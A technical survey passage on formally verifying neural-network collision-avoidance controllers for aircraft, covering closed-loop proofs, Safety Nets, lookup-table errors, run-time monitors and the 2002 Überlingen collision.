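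The counterexamples also do not show whether compression caused the faults, because Bak and Tran did not run the lookup table through the same encounters. If the table also turns the ownship into the intruder's path, a network that copied it perfectly would do the same. The counterexamples show that these networks do not always keep aircraft apart, but they are weaker evidence that the networks are worse than the table.

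Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for parts of the operating range. It had no path to a collision when the ownship flew at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, and the proof took about 32 minutes. Those speeds are at least 590 knots, faster than most unmanned aircraft fly. Bak and Tran also proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe at the fixed speeds from the HorizontalCAS proof, 200 and 185 ft/s. This took 60.6 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or at most about two processor-hours, even though the networks are larger than those of HorizontalCAS.

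These proofs apply to an aircraft that rounds its state before running the network. An operator relying on them would have to install the rounding step, which Bak and Tran expect to reduce performance slightly. Their analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that approach each other at 2,400 ft/s can cross the 1,000 ft width of the collision zone between checks. The published proofs do not cover these gaps, though Bak and Tran note that they could do so by enlarging the sets.

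### Checking each decision against a safe region

Engineers don't have to follow every encounter from start to finish if they know which states still leave a way to escape. Suppose a car is closing on a slower car at 10 m/s, and once a second it chooses whether to brake or keep its speed. Braking reduces the closing speed by 5 m/s every second, so the car needs 10 m to match the slower car's speed. If the gap is at least 20 m, either choice is safe, because keeping its speed for one second leaves at least 10 m. Between 10 and 20 m, it has to brake now, and below 10 m it can no longer brake in time.

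A controller therefore only has to make the right choice in the middle range, where the state is critical. If it always brakes there and the journey starts with a gap of at least 10 m, the car never hits the one in front, however long the journey lasts. An analyst can check each of these decisions separately.

Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, applied this idea to a small learned controller with two hidden layers of 16 units, using a conversion tool from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Two aircraft fly towards each other at equal horizontal speed, and each repeatedly chooses a vertical acceleration. One, the intruder, tries to intercept the other, the ownship, which can accelerate slightly harder. The controller learned by trial and error, with rewards for avoiding the intruder and for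 changing altitude as little as possible.

Genin and colleagues divided the possible states into 23.2 million cells. The network's decision mattered for the guarantee only in the critical cells, which numbered about 185,000, or 0.8% of the total. A solver proved the decision safe in 21,400 of the critical cells, about 12%. It found a counterexample in more than 90% of the remaining critical cells, so few were left undecided.

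This is strong evidence that a network small and simple enough to verify completely can still be a bad controller. But a counterexample in this experiment is a decision after which escape is no longer certain against the worst possible intruder. A collision follows only if the intruder exploits the mistake, and ordinary aircraft do not try to hit each other. Genin and colleagues also found that only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cell.

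### Proofs for unlimited time

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turned the idea of a safe region into a general method. It begins with a control envelope, a set of rules that permits some actions in each state and forbids the rest. A person proves the envelope safe with the help of a theorem prover, using a logic designed for programs that control moving objects. The proof identifies a region I of states with three properties:

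- Every permitted starting state is in I.
- No state in I is a collision.
- From any state in I, any action that the envelope permits keeps the system in I.

Together these imply that a controller which stays within the envelope never causes a collision. The remaining task is to prove that the network stays within it:

s ∈ I ⟹ N(s) ∈ E(s)

where N(s) is the network's action in state s and E(s) is the set of actions that the envelope permits there. This is an open-loop property, but the relevance premise holds for it because someone has already proved that every permitted action keeps the aircraft safe. The ten ACAS Xu properties have no such proof behind them, and Julian and Kochenderfer describe them as sanity checks.

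The new property is harder to verify than the old ones because safe distances usually depend on the square of a speed, while tools such as nnenum accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight lines and give nnenum the resulting linear problem. If nnenum finds a counterexample, a second solver checks whether it also violates the original condition. The method can therefore discard false alarms without missing any real violations.

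They tested the method on a version of VerticalCAS in which the intruder flies level, using an envelope that Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe. VerticalCAS has a separate network for each previous advisory.

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 |
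| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the ownship is following a climb advisory when the network switches to a strengthened descent advisory. A near mid-air collision occurs six seconds later.

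The two "safe" results do not show that the whole system is safe, because each advisory determines which network runs next, and one of the six unsafe networks could run a second later. Teuber and colleagues also left "clear of conflict" advisories out of the analysis, and they found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed when they allowed the intruder to climb or descend.

The six "unsafe" results also need cautious interpretation, because the method checks every state in the safe region, including states that the networks' own earlier decisions might never produce. Bak and Tran's counterexamples begin outside the system's range and follow the whole encounter, so they are better evidence of what would happen in flight. Julian and Kochenderfer also began at the start of an encounter, which helps explain why they could prove their version of VerticalCAS safe. They also used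 different networks, with five hidden layers of 25 units instead of six layers of 45.

### Closed-loop benchmarks

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 problems in an annual competition for closed-loop verification tools. One problem uses another version of VerticalCAS, with five hidden layers of 20 units. The ownship starts 129 to 133 ft above the intruder and is descending towards it, with 25 seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. It must stay more than 100 ft above or below the intruder at each of the next ten one-second steps.

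Each advisory allows the pilot several accelerations. The tools simplified the problem by modeling a pilot who always chooses either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the ownship closest to the intruder.

| Initial rate of descent | Middle acceleration | Least helpful acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |
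| 28.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |

Two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, settled all eight cases and agreed on all of them. A third, JuliaReach, tried only the middle acceleration and got the same answers, while the fourth tool reported no result for this problem. Each case took less than half a second.

Most of the violations reveal nothing about the network. Suppose the ownship starts 129 ft above the intruder, descending at 25.5 ft/s, and immediately pulls up at 10.7 ft/s², the strongest acceleration that the benchmark allows. After two seconds its height above the intruder is

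129 − 2 × 25.5 + 2 × 10.7 ≈ 99.5 ft

so it breaks the requirement whatever the controller does. The same is true at 28.5 ft/s. Only the violation at 22.5 ft/s depends on the network's choices.

A violation is also not necessarily a near mid-air collision, because the test ends after ten seconds, 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The proofs cover neither those last 15 seconds nor every sequence of accelerations that a pilot might choose. Choosing the least helpful acceleration each second does not always produce the worst encounter, because the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest in one second may trigger a better advisory in the next.

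Sasaki and colleagues report almost the same set of solved problems as in 2025, and the full ACAS Xu system is not among the 12. Sheikhi and Bak had proposed it as a benchmark in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (2023), with eight test cases of increasing difficulty. The easiest cases vary one quantity, such as the intruder's heading, while the hardest varies the intruder's position, heading and speed, along with the ownship's speed. They believed the hardest case was beyond the tools available at the time. They also suggested versions with position errors of 100 ft, inexact turns, delays of up to a quarter of a second, and intruders that turn. In their random simulations of the hardest case, collisions were dozens of times as frequent when the intruder held a constant turn as when it flew straight. Most of the published proofs assume that the intruder flies straight, so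 they exclude many of the dangerous encounters.

### Results and assumptions compared

The table below lists the main closed-loop results. "Exact" means that the analysis included no sensor errors.

| Study | Controller | Intruder | Sensors and response | Time horizon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer | VerticalCAS, 9 networks | Level flight | Exact; acceleration within 5 ft/s² of the average | Unlimited | Proved safe |
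| Julian and Kochenderfer | HorizontalCAS, 40 networks | Straight, 185 ft/s | Exact; ownship at 200 ft/s with exact turns | Unlimited | Proved safe |
| Julian and Kochenderfer | HorizontalCAS, 40 networks | Straight, 185 ft/s | Position errors of up to 5% | Unlimited | Not proved |
| Bak and Tran | ACAS Xu prototype, 45 networks | Straight, constant speed | Exact; immediate and exact turns | Whole encounter | Unsafe: real counterexamples |
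| Bak and Tran | The same networks with rounded states, ownship at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s | Straight, constant speed | Exact before rounding; immediate and exact turns | Whole encounter, checked once a second | Proved safe |
| Genin and colleagues | Small learned controller | Tries to intercept | Exact | Unlimited if every critical cell passes | 21,400 of 185,000 critical cells proved |
| Teuber and colleagues | VerticalCAS, 8 of 9 networks | Level flight | Exact; "clear of conflict" left out | Unlimited | 2 networks safe, 6 unsafe |
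| Sasaki and colleagues | VerticalCAS, 9 networks | Level flight | Exact; one fixed rule for the pilot's acceleration | 10 seconds | 3 of 8 cases proved, 5 violated |

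## Correcting the decisions that fail verification

The enforcement premise requires keeping the aircraft from flying decisions that fail the check, so engineers can add a component that corrects them during flight. Leino and colleagues proposed one such component, a correcting layer. They found that the requirements on each ACAS Xu network never contradict each other, so the layer always has a permitted advisory to choose, and its guarantee covers all 45 networks. But the layer enforces only the few written requirements, whereas a Safety Net enforces agreement with the whole lookup table.

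### How a Safety Net works

A Safety Net is a neural network with a store of exceptions. Before flight, engineers compare the network's advisories with the table's across the table's whole range, and wherever the two differ, the engineers copy the table's advisory into the store. In flight, a check module first looks up the current situation in the store. If there is an entry, the system issues the stored advisory. Otherwise it runs the network.

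The network can make many wrong decisions without causing harm, provided that the engineers have found all of them. A network that makes more wrong decisions only needs a larger store of corrections.

Suppose the toy network from earlier sections replaces a table with entries at x = 0, 0.1, ..., 1, and the table's output is "left" from 0.6 upwards. The unrepaired network disagrees with the table only at 0.6, so the store needs one entry. In flight, the system rounds x = 0.62 to 0.6, finds the entry and issues "left", as required. It also rounds 0.57 to 0.6 and issues "left", although no turn is required there.

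The rounding is essential. If the system looked for an entry at exactly 0.62, it would find none, run the network and issue "clear".

A correction also affects the next decision, because ACAS Xu uses the previous advisory to select which network to run. The system therefore has to store the advisory it issued, not the one the network produced.

### Checking boxes or checking grid points

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* introduced the Safety Net. Damour and colleagues divided the range of situations into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points of the ACAS Xu table. For each box b, they checked whether

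decisions_network(b) ⊆ decisions_table(b)

Every advisory the network can issue anywhere in a box must be one that the table gives somewhere in that box. DeepPoly, a fast verifier that answers either "yes" or "unknown", checked the boxes first, taking about a quarter of an hour per network design. Reluplex and another solver, Planet, then spent 48 to 63 hours on the boxes DeepPoly had left undecided. Boxes that failed went into the store.

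Covering the full range would have taken about 36.8 billion boxes. Damour and colleagues reduced this to 304,000 by fixing the ownship's speed at 438 ft/s, the intruder's at 414 ft/s, and the time until loss of vertical separation at zero. They argue that these speeds are the worst case most of the time and that slower aircraft receive similar advisories. That may be a reasonable basis for a first study, but it doesn't prove that the results hold at other speeds, so the guarantee applies only at these.

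The box condition also allows a network to disagree with the table at some points and still pass. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives a single advisory, and a network must give that advisory throughout the box to pass. In the others, the table gives more than one. If it gives a strong left turn at one corner and a strong right turn at another, a network that gives strong left at both corners still passes.

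Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, used a simpler check for HCAS and VCAS. They ran each network at every grid point and stored every disagreement. The check requires no solver, so a solver bug cannot hide an error, and the match at each grid point is exact. The result holds only for the machine that ran the check, so engineers would have to repeat it on the avionics processor, which may round differently.

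| | Box check (2021) | Grid check, HCAS (2026) | Grid check, VCAS (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases checked | 304,000 boxes | 2.15 million points | 36.5 million points |
| Speeds | 438 and 414 ft/s | Both 200 ft/s | Vertical rates up to 100 ft/s |
| Time until the aircraft meet | 0 s | Eight values, 0 to 60 s | 0 to 40 s in 1 s steps |
| Network agrees with table | 95.4 to 95.8% | 99.65% | 97.77% |
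| Size of networks | See below | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of store | See below | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | See below | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Between grid points | Network checked over the whole box | State rounded to the nearest point | State rounded to the nearest point |

The memory figures for the 2021 version are unreliable. Christensen and colleagues report sizes of 122 to 218 MB for its networks, but a network with six layers of 50 units has only about 13,000 weights, which take up roughly 53 KB.

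Overall agreement rates also overstate how well the networks match the ACAS Xu table in dangerous situations. Beyond 10,000 ft, the table issues "clear of conflict" 95% of the time, so a network that always answered "clear of conflict" would score 95% there. Within 5,000 ft, the table issues it only 15% of the time and mostly issues strong turns. Damour and colleagues found that agreement fell as the range got shorter, so the store matters most at short range.

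The check module and the store are conventional software, which engineers can develop and test under existing standards. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) presents an assurance case for the 2021 design that relies on those standards for the conventional software and on draft rules for the learned part.

### What "100% correct" means

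Christensen and colleagues claim that their Safety Nets give correct outputs at every grid point in the discretised operational design domain, the conditions for which the system is specified. Real encounters almost never fall exactly on a grid point, so the system rounds each state to the nearest one.

The HCAS grid spaces bearings to the intruder 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift a bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 21,000 ft away, that moves its apparent position sideways by about 1,650 ft, more than three times the horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision. The system could look up the advisory for an intruder that will pass well clear when the real one is on a collision course. It rounds again every second, and the steps in range get smaller as the aircraft approach, so later advisories may correct the mistake. An agreement check cannot show whether they do so in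 time. Bak and Tran's backward search could, because they designed it for controllers that round their inputs.

Rounding also departs from the original systems, which interpolate the scores between grid points, according to Christensen and colleagues. They leave a guarantee for the continuous range to future work.

#### The missing scores

The networks in the 2026 Safety Nets learned only which advisory is best at each grid point, and the store holds only advisories. Christensen and colleagues note that this leaves the system's behaviour at grid points unchanged. But ACAS Xu also uses the advisories' scores to handle uncertain positions and several intruders, which a system that holds only advisories cannot do. The "100%" figure therefore applies to a single intruder in an exactly known position.

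Leaving out the scores also weakens the case for using a network. Christensen and colleagues compare their Safety Nets with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X needs, and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS. But Julian and Kochenderfer's table for HCAS is only 40.6 MB, so the saving is about eightfold for HCAS, and it is about fivefold for VCAS. If only the best advisory matters, engineers could store it in one byte per grid point without a network. The tables would take about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, each smaller than the corresponding Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, slightly smaller than the one-byte table.

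A network is more useful at full scale, where a table with one byte per state would be far too large. The full ACAS Xu specification has about 1.2 billion states for each part of the problem, or 48 billion if there are 40 parts as in HCAS. At the HCAS error rate of 0.35%, the store would need 168 million entries. With four bytes for each of five inputs and one for the advisory, it would take up 3.5 GB, about seven times the memory of the flight computer that Christensen and colleagues cite. For the store to fit, the networks could disagree with the table at no more than about one point in 2,000. A more compact format would allow more disagreements, but nobody has yet built a Safety Net on this scale. Christensen and colleagues warn against treating their sizes as estimates for a production system.

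### Errors in the lookup table

"Correct" here also means only that the system's output matches the table. If the table gives bad advice, a Safety Net will give the same bad advice, even if it has to override a network that is right.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues tested a table directly in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They worked with the ACAS X development team on a version of ACAS Xa, which issues only vertical advisories. For each advisory, they derived a safe region, the set of encounters in which following that advisory forever avoids a near mid-air collision. They used a theorem prover to confirm that the regions are safe under their model.

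For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and the ownship receives "climb at 1,500 ft per minute or more". If the pilot responds at once, the model assumes an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 ft/s². The ownship reaches the required rate of 25 ft/s after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 ft. After t seconds it has gained at least

39 + 25(t − 3.1) ft

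which passes 100 ft at about 5.6 seconds. The encounter is in the safe region if the aircraft take longer than that to come within 500 ft horizontally. A slower response shrinks the region, especially since the model lets the pilot accelerate the wrong way during the delay.

Jeannin and colleagues compared these regions with the table's advisory at all 648.6 billion combinations of its grid values. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the test and another advisory would have passed. With a three-second delay, 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples. The other 97.7% included points where no advisory passed, so not all of them were safe.

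In one counterexample, the ownship is climbing and the intruder, 1,200 ft higher, is descending towards it. If neither changed course, they would pass each other's altitude well before they met. But the table issues a "do not climb" advisory, so the ownship levels off, and about 20 seconds later the intruder passes within 67 ft vertically. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that estimate.

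Most of the 15.2 billion counterexamples are less serious. The test assumes that the pilot follows one advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later. It often starts with a mild advisory to avoid disturbing the pilot unnecessarily. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore introduced a more lenient test, which an advisory passes if a later one could still prevent the collision. Across 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, between 31.6 million and 898.7 million points still failed, or 0.005% to 0.14% of the table.

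At one of these points, the aircraft are 1,500 ft apart horizontally and 300 ft vertically, both descending and closing slowly. The table's entry is an order for the ownship to keep descending. The ownship is already descending at 2,000 ft per minute, and the strongest descent the system can order is 2,500 ft per minute, which is too slow to get clear. An order to climb would have got it clear.

Not all of these failures are real dangers, because even the lenient test can reject advice that would turn out well. The percentages are not collision probabilities, and the tests covered only the table, without the adjustments that ACAS X makes to the scores in flight. Still, the results show that engineers cannot assume a table is safe just because a computer optimised it.

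The results do not transfer directly to ACAS Xu, whose table covers turns, or to later versions of ACAS Xa. They also do not cover states between grid points, where interpolation can make an advisory the best choice in the middle of a cell even if it is not the best at any corner.

### Handing control to a trusted controller

Jeannin and colleagues proposed in 2015 that ACAS X could use the safe regions in flight to check each final advisory and replace any that failed. Unlike a Safety Net, this would catch the table's errors as well as the network's.

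Their proposal is a form of run-time assurance. In the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller such as a neural network normally flies the aircraft. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state and switches to a simpler, trusted controller before the aircraft leaves the region in which that controller can keep it safe. ASTM International's standard practice F3269 covers the use of run-time assurance in aircraft. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (2022) combines monitors of this kind with verification before flight.

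Engineers have to prove that the trusted controller works throughout the safe region and that the switch to it always happens in time. The guarantee does not depend on the network, so they can retrain the network or make it larger without repeating the safety proof.

#### Switching in time

In the earlier example of a car closing on a slower one at 10 m/s, the trusted controller simply brakes. The car needs 10 m for braking and another 10 m for the second between checks, but a real monitor needs a wider margin. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the gap shrinks by 5 m more. If the sensor can be wrong by 2 m, the gap may be smaller than it appears. The monitor therefore has to switch when the measured gap falls below

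10 + 10 × (1 + 0.5) + 2 = 27 m

If engineers leave out any of these terms, the car can crash even though the braking controller is perfect.

Finding a trusted controller is harder for aircraft than for cars. A car can usually brake, but no equivalent action, including "clear of conflict", is safe for an aircraft in every encounter. In their 2016 tests, Jeannin and colleagues found between 11 and 14.2 billion grid points, about 2% of the table, at which no advisory passed even the lenient test. A monitor that first intervened at one of these points would have no proven advisory to issue, so it has to intervene earlier, while one is still available.

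If the monitor returns control to the network as soon as the aircraft is back inside the safe region, the network may steer straight for the boundary again, and the pilot could receive a series of contradictory orders. Julian and Kochenderfer had to block repeated reversals before their proof for VerticalCAS held for slow pilots. In a system with a monitor, such a rule would have to count reversals caused by the switch as well as those the network orders.

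### The cost of false alarms

A cautious monitor will sometimes reject good decisions. In the car example with the brake delay, the monitor must brake when the true gap is below 25 m. Because of the sensor error, it may also brake at any true gap up to 29 m.

False alarms can outnumber real ones by a wide margin when the network is rarely wrong. Let p be the share of the network's decisions that are dangerous, c the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of good decisions that it wrongly rejects. Some wrongful rejections will themselves create a danger, for example by turning the aircraft towards a second intruder. Let r be the share that do. If the replacement always works when the network really was wrong, the rate of dangerous decisions changes from p to

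p(1 − c) + (1 − p) f r

In a hypothetical example, the network makes one dangerous decision in 100,000, and the monitor catches every dangerous decision but also rejects one good decision in 1,000. The monitor then intervenes about 101 times in 100,000 decisions, and about 100 of those interventions are unnecessary. It makes the aircraft safer only if fewer than about 1% of the unnecessary interventions create a danger. A better network is harder for a monitor to improve on because it makes fewer dangerous decisions for the monitor to catch.

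The choice of test also has a large effect on the number of interventions. In Jeannin and colleagues' 2016 comparison, the strict test found at least 14.8 billion counterexamples after checking only 196 billion of the table's states, while the lenient test found at most 0.9 billion among all 648 billion. A monitor based on the strict test would therefore overrule the table in at least 16 times as many states, often when a later advisory would have solved the problem anyway. A monitor based on the lenient test would intervene less often, but it relies on the system to issue that later advisory and on the pilot to follow it.

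Christensen and colleagues say that TCAS II's false alerts add unnecessarily to pilots' workload, and a monitor that intervened needlessly could do the same. On an unmanned aircraft that follows advisories automatically, the more likely effects are unnecessary manoeuvres and interrupted missions.

### Verifying the monitor

The safety argument now rests on the monitor, so someone has to verify the monitor too. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, a tool that does this for monitors written in Copilot, a language NASA uses for experimental drones and rovers. An engineer writes the monitor's conditions in Copilot, and a compiler translates them into C code that can run on the vehicle. CopilotVerifier proves for each monitor that the C code behaves as the Copilot version specifies.

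One of their examples is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the average of the last five temperatures falls below 18 °C, and off when it rises above 21 °C. In Copilot, the temperatures form an endless sequence. The C program has limited memory, so it keeps five numbers and overwrites the oldest each time a new one arrives. CopilotVerifier proves that the two versions match in two stages:

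1. At the start, the five numbers in the C program's memory equal the first five in the Copilot sequence.
2. If the memory and the sequence match before a step, and both versions receive the same new temperature, they give the same commands and still match afterwards.

The two versions therefore agree after any number of steps. This kind of proof, which pairs the states of two programs and shows that they stay paired, is called a bisimulation. CopilotVerifier also proves that the C program cannot crash, or that it crashes only when the Copilot version would.

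The verification work exposed bugs in the Copilot compiler, including unsafe use of memory and wrongly generated code. In one case, the C code for the function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 for an input of zero, instead of the 0 that Copilot defines. A collision monitor that used this function to decide whether an intruder was above or below would have given the wrong answer when both aircraft were at exactly the same height. The developers have fixed these bugs. Building the verifier took just under a year, which suggests that checking monitors this thoroughly is practical.

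CopilotVerifier's proof covers an intermediate form of the C program, so it could miss a fault in the later translation to machine code. It shows that the monitor calls the right function at the right moment, but other programmers write that function. In a collision-avoidance system, the function would discard the network's advisory and issue the replacement, and it would need its own verification.

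Scott and colleagues state that CopilotVerifier also leaves validating the monitor's specification to other methods. If an engineer sets the car's threshold at 20 m and forgets the brake delay, the tool will prove that the C code switches at 20 m but won't detect the omission.

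## Whether flight stays within what was verified

Proofs about collision-avoidance networks depend on assumptions about speeds, sensors, pilots and other aircraft. The coverage premise is that real encounters satisfy those assumptions. In the formula for a system's overall failure rate, q is the share of encounters that do. A proof cannot measure q, which depends on the traffic, the equipment and the people involved.

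### Reduced speeds and distances

The verified range can be much smaller than the range in which the aircraft will fly. The 2026 Safety Net for HCAS covers only one speed, 200 ft/s or about 118 knots. Christensen and colleagues also limited the distance to the intruder to 56,000 ft, but the standard requires surveillance of head-on traffic out to 14 nautical miles, about 85,000 ft.

Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 200 ft/s, close a 56,000 ft gap in 140 seconds. At 1,200 knots, the highest closing speed in the standard, they would close it in 28 seconds, and even the full 85,000 ft would take only 42 seconds.

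The right advisory also depends on speed. Depending on the two aircraft's speeds, an intruder approaching from the side may reach the crossing point at the same time as the ownship or long before it. The HCAS networks receive distance, bearing and relative heading, but not speeds, so they would issue the same advisory in both cases.

Covering the missing conditions multiplies the work. Each part of the full ACAS Xu problem has an estimated 1.2 billion states, about 22,000 times as many as one HCAS network handles. The difference between the two systems is even larger than this ratio indicates, because the real ACAS Xu can combine vertical and horizontal advisories and also tracks reversals and coordination with the other aircraft. HCAS reduces all of this to a single number for the previous advisory.

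### What an operational design domain has to list

A good description of the operational design domain would let an engineer decide whether the proof applies to any given flight. Researchers disagree about how much it should contain. Christensen and colleagues list the ranges of the network's inputs, while others also include the weather, the time of day and the pilot's reaction time. Christensen and colleagues treat the two lists as equivalent for their purposes. That is reasonable for a claim that the network agrees with the lookup table, which depends only on the inputs. A claim that the network keeps aircraft apart needs the longer list, because a pilot's late response can cause a collision even when every input is in range.

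Some of the most important conditions are in the description of how the system will operate. The system flies in European Class C airspace, which is controlled, and every aircraft carries ADS-B equipment that broadcasts its position. The two aircraft do not coordinate their manoeuvres, and the pilot checks that an advisory is safe before following it.

An aircraft can detect some departures from the domain by comparing each input with its permitted range. Christensen and colleagues point out that these checks are simple and deterministic, and that the wider system must handle any input that fails. For HCAS, nearly every real encounter would fail, because the domain contains only one speed and an aircraft flying at 201 ft/s is outside it. Engineers could allow a tolerance, but they would have to verify the system's behaviour within it too.

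Range checks also miss any condition that is not an input. The table below suggests what an aircraft could monitor instead.

| Condition | Example of a departure | Possible way to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and distance | The intruder flies at 600 ft/s | Range check on the measured value |
| Intruder's motion | The intruder starts to turn | Comparison of successive positions, after a few seconds |
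| Sensor accuracy | The position error exceeds the stated limit | Comparison with an independent sensor |
| Number of aircraft | A second intruder appears | Count of the tracked aircraft |
| Pilot's response | The ownship is still level several seconds after an order to descend | Comparison of its vertical rate with the advisory |
| Detection | The intruder broadcasts nothing | Radar or a camera, if the aircraft has one |

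Detecting that a flight has left the verified conditions does not restore the guarantee. Many automated functions can switch off outside their domain and leave the task to a person, but a collision-avoidance system is already the last resort. Unless a trusted backup controller covers the new conditions, the system can only give unverified advice or no advice.

### Sensor errors and late detection

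The HorizontalCAS proof failed when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the sensed position of the intruder to be wrong by up to 5% of its distance. At 20,000 ft, that is 1,000 ft in each direction, twice the horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision. The sensor reading may then not show on which side the intruder will pass. Adding the error also made the network analysis about a hundred times slower. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily or blocking repeated ones, but do not report a proof with either change.

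Position errors are a particular problem for turning advisories. According to *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011), TCAS issues only vertical advisories because its horizontal data are very noisy. A system that orders turns therefore needs better horizontal data than TCAS has.

A sensor may also detect an intruder late. The HorizontalCAS proof starts with intruders at the edge of the sensing range, so it does not apply to one that first appears much closer. Julian and Kochenderfer did examine how close an intruder could start. They required its initial position (x, y), measured ahead of and to the side of the ownship, to satisfy

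(x − vt)² + y² > (vt + d)²

where v is the ownship's speed of 200 ft/s, d is 2,000 ft, and t is the time for which the ownship could fly straight and still keep that distance. The excluded positions form a circle. With t = 24 seconds, the circle extends 11,600 ft ahead of the ownship and the proof succeeded. With t = 20 seconds, it extends only 10,000 ft ahead and the proof failed. An intruder that the sensors first detect 11,000 ft straight ahead is therefore outside the guarantee, even if it is flying straight at the assumed speed.

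### Several intruders

The same calculation is relevant to encounters with more than one intruder. Julian and Kochenderfer observe that the ownship may have to move closer to one aircraft while avoiding another. Suppose the ownship turns right to avoid intruder A and delays its response to intruder B. If B is still outside the larger circle when the ownship starts responding to it, the network can avoid B.

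This reasoning treats the intruders one after the other. If both are close, the safe turn away from A may lead towards B, and no published proof about these networks covers that case. ACAS Xu combines the scores for all the intruders before it chooses an advisory, so a proof about the best advisory for each one does not determine the final choice. The number of situations also grows quickly, from HCAS's 53,792 combinations of distance, bearing and heading for one intruder to about 2.9 billion for two.

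### Intruders that turn or respond

Most of the proofs assume the intruder flies straight. An intruder flying at 185 ft/s and turning at 1 degree per second ends up about 640 ft to the side of its original path after 20 seconds, which is enough to turn a safe pass into a near mid-air collision. At 0.2 degrees per second, the largest rate in Julian and Kochenderfer's successful proof, the shift is only about 130 ft.

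An intruder with its own collision-avoidance system may respond to the ownship. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on, one flying north and the other south. If both turn right, they separate. If the northbound aircraft turns right and the southbound one turns left, both move east and may still collide. Two identical networks with identical data would turn the same way, but sensor noise or different previous advisories could lead one to turn right and the other left. Real systems can avoid this by coordinating, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) notes that advisories on different aircraft are not completely independent.

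Coordination works only if the other aircraft has a working system that can issue advisories. According to SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety material, European rules allow an aircraft to fly with its TCAS out of service for up to 10 days, or three in Germany. Crews can also select a mode that warns of nearby traffic without issuing advisories. *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020), a presentation by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, counted an average of 50 flights a day over 14 days that used this mode for more than five minutes above about 10,000 ft. *AIRHILT* (2025), in discussing conflicts near airports, adds that TCAS by design does not issue its advisories at low altitude.

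### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at about 36,000 ft over southern Germany. Both had TCAS. The air traffic controller noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS then advised the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Boeing's crew followed the advisory, while the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller's instruction.

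BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, reconstructs the Boeing's last minute from its recorders.

| Seconds before the collision | Event on the Boeing |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of nearby traffic |
| 36 | TCAS issues "descend" |
| 34 | The crew switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 22 | The descent reaches 1,500 ft/min, and TCAS issues "increase descent" |
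| 12 | The descent reaches about 2,600 ft/min |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 ft |

The collision killed all 69 people on the Tupolev and both people on the Boeing, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

The two advisories would have worked together. The Boeing descended by about 1,100 ft, so it would have passed well below the Tupolev even if the Tupolev had only stayed level. But the order to descend was good only if the Tupolev did not descend as well. Julian and Kochenderfer's VerticalCAS proof similarly assumes that the intruder flies level.

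The Boeing's response would also have fallen outside that proof. The loosest version of the proof that succeeded requires an aircraft ordered to descend to accelerate downward at 7.2 ft/s² or more. The Boeing took 12 seconds to reach 1,500 ft/min, an average of about 2 ft/s². Yet its crew began to respond within about two seconds, and FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that they were the only people involved whom the investigators did not fault. An assumption that excludes this crew's response will exclude many ordinary responses.

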